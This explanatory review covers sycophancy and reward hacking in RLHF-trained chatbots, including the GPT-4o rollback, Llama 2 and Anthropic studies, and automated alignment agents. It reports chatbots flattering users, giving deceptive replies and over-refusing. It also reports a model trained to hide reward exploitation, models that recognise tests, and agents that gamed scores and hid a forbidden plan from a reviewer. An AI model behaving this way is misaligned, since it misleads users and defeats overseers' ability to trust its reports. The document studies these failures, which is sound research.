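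Sharma and colleagues asked five chatbots to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. The comments became more positive when users said they liked the work and more negative when they said they disliked it. Naveed and Fain repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini in 2026, using another AI model to compare the comments. Leaving out ties, the comments were more positive than usual in 94.7% of cases after "I really like" and in 2.2% after "I really dislike". Instructions to put accuracy first narrowed the gap, with rates of 65.2% and 7.1%.

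Personal information has a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on questions that invited them to endorse something they shouldn't. When a profile of the user came directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised it, even when the personality was someone else's, while a long stretch of impersonal text slightly lowered it. Some of the effect therefore came from any sign that the models were talking to a person with a life and views, rather than from the particular user's opinions.

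None of this shows that human feedback caused the behaviour. People often praise what a friend likes, and a model could have learned to do the same from human writing before any RLHF. The best evidence that reinforcement learning adds to the behaviour comes from Sharma and colleagues, who measured sycophancy during that stage of Claude 2's training. As training continued, the model more often matched its comments to the user's taste and repeated the user's mistakes.

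A more controlled experiment found a small effect, but it used an AI judge instead of people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model against written marking schemes. Some emphasised qualities such as empathy and supportiveness, and others played them down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher under the schemes that emphasised these qualities. The researchers had searched for qualities likely to produce this result. When they picked qualities at random, the effects went in both directions.

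Wen and colleagues' programming model produced faulty programs that passed tests people wrote later and that it had never seen. The model may have learned to anticipate the evaluator, but a simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs that handled easy cases, and hurried people test easy cases. Its programs could pass without the model having any information about the evaluators.

The clearest example of a model that serves its grader is one that Anthropic deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it as an exercise in detecting hidden aims. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a version that other researchers can study. This work demonstrates that a language model can learn to exploit a grader's known weaknesses, but because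 the model was trained to do so, the work can't show whether ordinary RLHF would produce the same behaviour, or how often.

Models also differ from people in what happens when feedback stops. Butler's high achievers did worse once they expected no further grade, but a model that has learned to please its raters will keep agreeing with users after training ends, because the tendency is stored in its parameters. It will stop only if it has learned to tell from something in the prompt that its answers aren't being scored.

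## Records from deployed systems and repeated feedback rounds

Developers have trained working systems on people's feedback since at least 2000, and some have published the results. These records cover weeks or months, while most experiments on training with human judges lasted minutes or hours. During that time, people used a system for their own purposes or compared answers from successive versions.

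### A chat-room agent with dwindling rewards

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, an agent whose chat-room users gradually stopped rewarding it. The researchers connected Cobot to LambdaMOO, an online text world where people chatted in virtual rooms. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two people or staying silent. Anyone could reward or punish it with a command, and it also counted a hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions, and 254 people responded to it 3,171 times.

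Cobot learned what its keenest trainers wanted, even though its average reward per action fell over the five months. Such a fall would normally mean that an agent was getting worse. One of these trainers, whom the researchers call User M, rewarded "roll calls", a game in which someone announces an opinion and everyone who shares it joins in. Cobot's policy for User M eventually chose roll calls 99% of the time, but User M and another dedicated trainer responded less and less often. Isbell and colleagues concluded that satisfied users see no need to keep rewarding an agent.

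Total reward can fall even as an agent improves if the user gives feedback less often. Suppose a user likes 60 of an agent's first 100 actions, dislikes 40 and responds to half of each. The agent gets 30 rewards and 20 punishments, a total of +10. Later the user likes 90 actions in 100 and dislikes 10, but responds to only a tenth of each. The agent gets 9 rewards and 1 punishment, a total of +8.

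Users may also have grown tired of Cobot. Isbell and colleagues thought that people on LambdaMOO valued novelty, so a popular feature could become an irritation, but they based this on their own experience there and found it hard to measure. One user seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had been several before. Boredom could explain the falling number of responses just as well as satisfaction does, and the detailed evidence for satisfaction comes from only two people.

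User M gave 594 of the 3,171 responses, nearly a fifth, while 218 of the 254 users gave 20 or fewer. Isbell and colleagues had expected this imbalance. They made Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and combine the policies of whoever was in the room, so User M's taste for roll calls had little effect on anyone else. If developers train one policy on everybody's clicks, the people who click most have the most influence unless the developers correct for it.

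### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first attempts to run RLHF repeatedly on a large chatbot. Crowdworkers talked to Anthropic's models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters, and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. Roughly every week, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and gave the policies to the crowdworkers.

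Bai and colleagues wanted fresh data because their reward models became less reliable at high scores. In one test, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against only one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the one used in training scored it higher, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. They blamed a shortage of comparisons between very good answers, which newer policies could supply.

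They tested whether fresh data helped by comparing two training runs with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. In one run, all the comparisons came from the earliest models. In the other, a third came from those models, a third from models that used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, and a third from the regularly updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model from the second run. Since both runs used the same amount of data, the gain must have come from the choice of answers people compared. But success was again judged by crowdworkers' preference, so the experiment doesn't show that the answers were more accurate.

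Anthropic kept the old comparisons and trained a new policy in each round instead of continuing to train the previous one. Both choices also worked well in Wolf and colleagues' later simulation.

The comparisons became harder to predict as the models improved. The latest reward model matched crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for answers from the earliest models, 70% for the best-of-several answers and 67% for answers from the updated policies. If every pair within a group had the same gap in quality and the reward model always picked the better answer, the Bradley–Terry formula would put that gap at about 1.0 points for the earliest models and 0.7 for the updated ones. Bai and colleagues also interpret the decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. But these figures measure the reward model's accuracy, so they can't show whether people also made more mistakes.

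Some of the feedback made the assistant less useful. Early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. To collect data on harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful of two replies. The reward model learned from these choices what to avoid but not how to answer a difficult request well, and it gave even a plain refusal a very high score. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

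RLHF also lowered the scores of Anthropic's smaller models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored about the same or higher. Most of these tests have fixed answers, so the lower scores are more direct evidence of harm than a change in approval would be. The smaller models may have done worse because nearly all the comparisons used answers written by the largest model, which were unlike their own.

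### Five versions of Llama 2

Meta collected far more feedback for its Llama 2 chatbot. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators made 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last. Meta used these comparisons to train five successive versions with RLHF. It collected new ones before each round to keep its reward models accurate on the latest version's answers.

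By Meta's measures, the Llama 2 chatbot improved. With GPT-4 as the judge, the last version beat OpenAI's ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Human evaluators, who saw a different set of prompts, preferred Llama 2 in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, leaving about 32.5% in which they preferred ChatGPT.

The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained it to imitate high-scoring answers from the second version only. The problem went away when Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions, although *Llama 2* gives no figures. The raters' judgements probably weren't at fault, since Meta fixed the problem by reusing older answers rather than collecting different opinions.

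Judging seems to have become harder here too. Annotators rated how much better their chosen answer was. Over the 14 batches, they chose "negligibly better" or "unsure" far more often and "significantly better" less often. Such near-ties are less useful for training. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched the annotators' choices on 80.7% of the pairs with a significantly better answer, but on only 54.7% of the near-ties, where guessing would give 50%.

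Meta attributes the near-ties to its models getting better and increasingly producing two good answers. But as the project went on, Meta also asked annotators to write harder prompts and recruited more annotators. Any of these changes could have made annotators less sure of their choices.

In the final evaluation, Meta noticed that people preferred Llama 2's answers to some factual questions because of their style. Both chatbots had answered these questions correctly, so one would expect people to choose on something other than accuracy.

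Meta also looked for overoptimisation by scoring its models with a second reward model, trained on public data. The two reward models' scores had not diverged, and Meta suggests that the repeated rounds may have helped. But this check, like Coste and colleagues' combined reward models, would miss a preference that both groups of raters shared.

Other researchers can't easily check either company's results. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to repeated RLHF with open models, notes that neither project made all its data, models and training details available.

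### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

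OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gives more detail. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback from users, their saved memories and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

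An invented example shows how this could happen even if the main signal still counted for most of the reward. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.3 points above answers that agree with a false belief, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the agreeing answers 0.5 points above corrections. Before training, 30% of the model's answers agree. With an optimisation pressure of 4, training on the main signal alone cuts that share to about 11%. If the thumbs ratings make up a fifth of the reward, corrections lead by only 0.14 points, and the same pressure cuts the share only to about 20%. Training still reduces agreement with false beliefs, but the resulting model agrees almost twice as often as one trained on the main signal alone.

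OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small group of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had to weigh the users' approval against the testers' unease, and it released the update.

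The A/B tests couldn't have settled whether the model had improved. They relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on these measures even if its answers were no better. The expert testers applied a different standard, so their doubts were more informative than one would expect from so few people.

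OpenAI's accounts establish what the company changed, what its tests showed and that it withdrew the update. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is an inference, which it qualifies with words such as "early assessment" and "likely". OpenAI could have tested this explanation by training the same update without the thumbs data, then without the changes to memory, and measuring sycophancy each time. Neither account reports such an experiment or gives a figure for how sycophantic the withdrawn version was. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

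It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. The first account describes them as part of how OpenAI normally teaches its models, while the second describes an additional reward added in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had never used such a reward before, and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

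After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try updates early, and weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily when it uses feedback.

### Measured sycophancy in later models

OpenAI published sycophancy scores that August in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the safety tests for its next main model. On a set of prepared conversations, where lower scores are better, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were less common with the fast version than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

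The improvement is large, but the scores on prepared conversations are weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. That made the score a proxy reward, and a model trained on one should do well on similar tests. The results from real conversations are more convincing because they come from a random sample of replies, but OpenAI calls them preliminary in the card and does not explain who or what judged the replies. The comparison is also with the GPT-4o available that summer, so it does not show how the withdrawn version would have scored.

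*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that reducing obvious flattery is an improvement in the short term. But it warns that training against measurable sycophancy could leave a kind that people don't notice, which would be more dangerous. The A/B results can't rule this out if the judge of those replies also missed the subtler kind.

OpenAI still used feedback from users to train ChatGPT's router, a program that decided which version of GPT-5 should answer. The training signals included when people switched models and which responses they preferred. OpenAI combined these with measured correctness, which gave the router some protection against simply learning what people like.

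The GPT-5 card also warns that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward, a problem like the one in Wen and colleagues' experiment. When researchers asked about images but left the images out, they classified 87% of the replies from OpenAI's earlier o3 model as deceptive. For the reasoning version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had rewarded for admitting that it couldn't complete a task, the figure was 9%. The card does not attribute o3's behaviour to human graders in particular, so this is evidence about imperfect rewards in general.

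Later OpenAI reports make sycophancy hard to track. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) includes such tests but has no separate section on sycophancy. A chatbot could discourage people from depending on it and still agree with their mistakes, so a test for emotional reliance can't replace one for sycophancy.

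In the GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in older reports, because its policies, graders and test sets change. A change of grader can amount to evaluator drift, which OpenAI addresses by running earlier models on the current tests. A low score can also result from grader error. In *GPT-5.5*, OpenAI attributes a poor result for hateful content to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow.

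Different kinds of test can disagree, as they did in April 2025 and again with GPT-5.6. OpenAI simulated long conversations with users at risk of self-harm, and the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% for the larger of two new ones, a statistically significant drop. Tests with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI released the model while it continued to look for the reason for the drop. These tests counted bad replies, whereas the A/B tests of GPT-4o measured approval, so they are better evidence that the model was safe. But the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and ordinary use may contain too few like them to reveal a change.

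OpenAI also used people's complaints to test GPT-5.6. It collected conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, and an AI grader with web access checked how the new models answered the same questions. Users only had to notice that something was wrong, because the grader decided what was true. The larger model made about 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor. The reduction was about as large on two sets of questions that OpenAI had not chosen from users' complaints. This comparison was needed because a new model with different weaknesses could do better on questions that older models got wrong without being more accurate overall.

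All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded, and warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. If a model can recognise a test for sycophancy, its score may improve more than its behaviour in ordinary conversations.

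### Missing comparisons

None of these companies published results for a comparison model developed over the same months without the human feedback. Kluger and DeNisi had to discard most studies of people for lack of a similar comparison. Anthropic came closest, by testing models before and after RLHF and by comparing old and new feedback in equal amounts. Successive commercial releases usually differ in their data, size and training methods as well as in the feedback. We therefore can't conclude that the new reward alone caused the fall in sycophancy from GPT-4o to GPT-5, or that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone caused the rise in April 2025.

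Companies also choose what to publish, and they have a reason to leave out failures, though they may have to explain one the public has already noticed. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, but it published two accounts of the update within about a week of releasing it. The public might never notice a model becoming slightly more agreeable with each update. By the time of those accounts, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year without a sycophancy test in its release process. We therefore can't tell from its published record whether sycophancy jumped in April or had been rising for months, though OpenAI could find out by testing any earlier versions it has kept.

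## Trials of remedies in AI training

OpenAI promised several changes at once after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, so it is impossible to tell from its record which of them helped. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative, but the remedy still has to address the particular fault. A clearer marking scheme might help a rater whose standards shift to score more consistently, but it won't help the rater see a bug they can't detect. Penalizing agreement or using a new reward model changes what training rewards, but doesn't improve anyone's ability to judge answers.

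### Errors that raters can't see

One remedy is to use another AI to point out the errors. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model it trained to criticise ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT found more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported nonexistent ones. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone and found about as many real ones.

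False alarms become a bigger problem as the criticised model improves. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of faulty programs and 10% of good ones. If 40 programs in 100 are faulty, it objects to 32 faulty ones and 6 good ones, so 84% of its objections are right. If only 5 are faulty, it objects to 4 faulty ones and 9 or 10 good ones, so only about 30% of its objections are right. The critic's error rates haven't changed, but a rater who has learned to trust it will now reject more good programs than bad ones.

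Developers could also replace the rater with an AI judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, where nobody can look up the right answer. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The test used 92 pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. The models had to say which proposal that researcher preferred.

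The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would be right 77% of the time, based on the scores of people who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher in question.

Even the 60% may be due in large part to luck. With 92 pairs, a model whose preferences were unrelated to the experts' would typically score within about five points of 50%. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 models with no skill would score about 60% on average. This assumes the models are independent, which they probably aren't. Fable 5 may have some real skill, since its score also rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. None of the other 18 models scored clearly above chance.

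Some of the models' mistakes are easy to correct. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. Another bias is harder to remove. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. The models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. But when both proposals answered the same question, how well they answered it seemed to drive 42% of the models' judgements. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but the test covered only 18 pairs. Developers can't hide the question from a judge of chatbot answers, because a good answer has to respond to it.

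Some models did better when shown examples of researchers' preferences, but not always because their judgement had improved. Their explanations suggest that they often tried to work out which techniques particular researchers liked. A model that judges this way has learned about its evaluators, as a sycophantic chatbot does.

The experts may not have judged as well as they could have, either. One commenter on *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models used little computation and had no web search. The schedule supports the first point: researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them. The experts and the models might both have judged differently with more time.

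A low score on this test also means only that a model disagrees with experts, who may be wrong about which research would succeed. Models do much better when experimental results determine the score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them design experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. To reach the same score as the best human expert on each problem, the best model, Opus 5.5, needed less computation by a factor of about 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). These models could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, whereas a judge of proposals sees no results.

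Another approach is to look for training methods that work even when the judge is weaker than the model. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, AI agents searched for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Their score was the share of a performance gap they closed, where 1 means that the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents reached 0.97 on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Calculating that score requires correct labels, though. A developer whose raters can't recognise a correct answer would have to find a method on tasks with known answers and hope that it also works on tasks without them.

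### Standards that shift

Developers could check raters for drift as exam boards check markers, by mixing already judged pairs of chatbot answers into the raters' work. To detect a change in how much weight raters give to style, developers would need pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other is better written. If one answer is better in both respects, a rater will prefer it however much weight they give to style.

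Developers would also need many such pairs. Suppose a rater chose the more accurate answer in 70% of them at the start of a project and 50% at the end. With 100 pairs each time, the difference is about three standard errors. With 20 pairs each time, it is only 1.3, which chance could easily explain. And if developers reuse only pairs on which the rater first chose the more accurate answer, they will find drift even when the rater hasn't changed, as exam boards do when they re-mark only answers that passed.

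Anchor pairs like these detect drift but don't correct it, so developers would still have to retrain the rater or give less weight to the later judgements. The evidence for the method comes mainly from exams, and the exam markers Baird and colleagues studied did not drift within a season.

Recalibration usually means having raters compare their judgements and talk about the differences. Baig and colleagues tried this with the safety researchers. Four people scored each proposal alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair, so two people couldn't raise the figure just by persuading each other:

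| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

In an experiment by Baig and colleagues, agreement rose from 53% to 68% when researchers discussed their judgements and only the confident ones were kept. Discussion alone did not raise agreement overall. It may have helped the confident researchers, whose agreement rose by nine points, but that is only about one standard error with 76 comparisons before and 65 after. Most of the benefit could come from discarding uncertain judgements, which left less than a fifth of the data. The experiment also compared people with one another on a single occasion, so it can't show whether discussion keeps their standards steady over several months.

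The recorded discussions suggest why talking had a limited effect. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can quickly correct these problems. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from differences in how much weight researchers gave to importance, novelty and the chance of success.

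Those last disagreements arose even though everyone had the same written criteria. Unless criteria include how to trade off one quality against another, two raters can follow them faithfully and choose different answers, and the same rater could choose differently at different times. The AI judges also had the criteria and still favoured proposals that answered the question well.

### Replacing approval with checks

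A rater's choice between two answers doesn't identify what was wrong with the rejected one. People benefit from seeing the correct solution, and the nearest equivalent for a model is training on an example of a good answer. When a program can test the result, developers can also use tests instead of a rater's approval, but the tests must be thorough. Wen and colleagues' programming model produced more convincing errors when training rewarded it for passing only the two easiest tests, and more correct programs when it had to pass all of them.

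*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied this idea to sycophancy and nine other failures, including deception and invented facts. Each failure had three to five public tests. Teams of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model, tried them and read one another's results. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a search lasted up to 48 hours. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that also reduced sycophancy automatically.

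The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores for each failure using a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by exploiting one test. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

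The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In most cases they improved behaviour in Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise, as one would expect from overoptimisation. This suggests that developers who add a single sycophancy test to their training shouldn't rely on the same test to judge the result.

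The improvement varied a lot. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception. Sycophancy seems to have been harder. When Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with parts of the system removed, the comparison runs that kept the part being tested closed 23% and 29% of the gap. When they told agents to look for more original methods, the sycophancy method the agents found scored at least as well on the tests but did worse in Petri's conversations.

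The agents' choice of training methods offers some evidence on whether corrections or comparisons work better. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own improved answers, which is close to giving it corrections. For power seeking, 95% trained it on preferences between answers. For two other failures, the agents began with example answers and switched to preferences when preferences worked better. Neither kind of feedback was best for every failure, but this isn't a controlled comparison, because the agents were following earlier research and their own scores.

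Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and no chance to revise it after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result does show that agents can try far more ideas than people could when they have an automatic score that takes few resources to compute.

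Agents can exploit such a score too. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. If a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score from ten submissions of that method will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Other agents copied the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the AI that reviewed it. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported as best came from these attempts.

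In a further trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the model's Petri score to 65%. That is very little data compared with the 1.4 million human comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the agent had used Petri scores to choose its method, so 65% is a generous estimate, and the score covers only the ten failures.

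These methods need a test that can detect the failure. A program can check a sum or whether a model repeats a known falsehood, but not whether advice about a quarrel was wise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that when research is hard to check, AI agents could produce work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent intends harm. Developers would then wrongly believe they had made a model safe. Wen and colleagues' evaluators made the same kind of mistake on a small scale when they approved wrong answers.

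### Learning only from what is wrong

Quan Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, proposes a more radical change, in which developers ask raters what is wrong with an answer rather than which answer is better, and train the model mainly to avoid those faults. Cheng argues that how good an answer is depends on the reader, the situation and many qualities that affect one another. A comparison reduces all this to one choice, so a model may learn a simpler trait that chosen answers tend to share, such as agreeing with the user. But errors, Cheng says, are separate and checkable. Each prohibition permanently rules out some answers, and after enough prohibitions nearly all the remaining answers should be acceptable.

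Cheng supports the proposal with other people's experiments and presents no new ones. Negative Sample Reinforcement, for example, trains a model by making wrong solutions to maths problems less probable, and never rewards right ones. Cheng reports that it matched PPO, the usual algorithm in RLHF, on two sets of maths problems. Cheng also cites Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. This method did better than ordinary RLHF on tests of harmlessness.

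The maths result depends on identifying every wrong answer. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are right, 50% are wrong but plausible and 30% are obviously wrong. If a program detects all the errors, training can remove them and leave only right answers. Asking raters what is wrong doesn't help them see plausible errors. If hurried raters detect only the obvious ones, removing those raises the share of right answers from 20% to 29%, but also raises the share of plausible errors from 50% to 71%.

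A model can also obey prohibitions by saying very little, and Anthropic's early reward model gave even plain refusals very high scores. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need positive feedback, and would use prohibitions mainly for safety, facts and logic. Even in those areas, rules can conflict, such as one against revealing private information and one against withholding a warning.

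Sycophancy is a harder case for the proposal than Cheng suggests. "Do not endorse a false belief" is a clear rule when the belief is about muscle and fat, but people disagree about who was to blame in a quarrel, and Chatbot Arena's users most favoured undeserved agreement on questions of that kind. Cheng also cites Sharma and colleagues to support the claim that Claude, which Anthropic trained with a constitution, is less sycophantic than other chatbots. But Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's training, and chatbots from different companies differ in many ways besides whether their training used prohibitions.

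Cheng predicts that more capable models will give shorter, denser and less sycophantic answers because they have learned more about what to leave out. Confirming this prediction would only weakly support the theory, since a model could also become less sycophantic by knowing more facts. In a better test, two groups of raters would see the same answers. One group would say which answer is better, and the other would say what is wrong with them. Researchers would then train a copy of the same model on each group's judgements, and experts with plenty of time would check the results.
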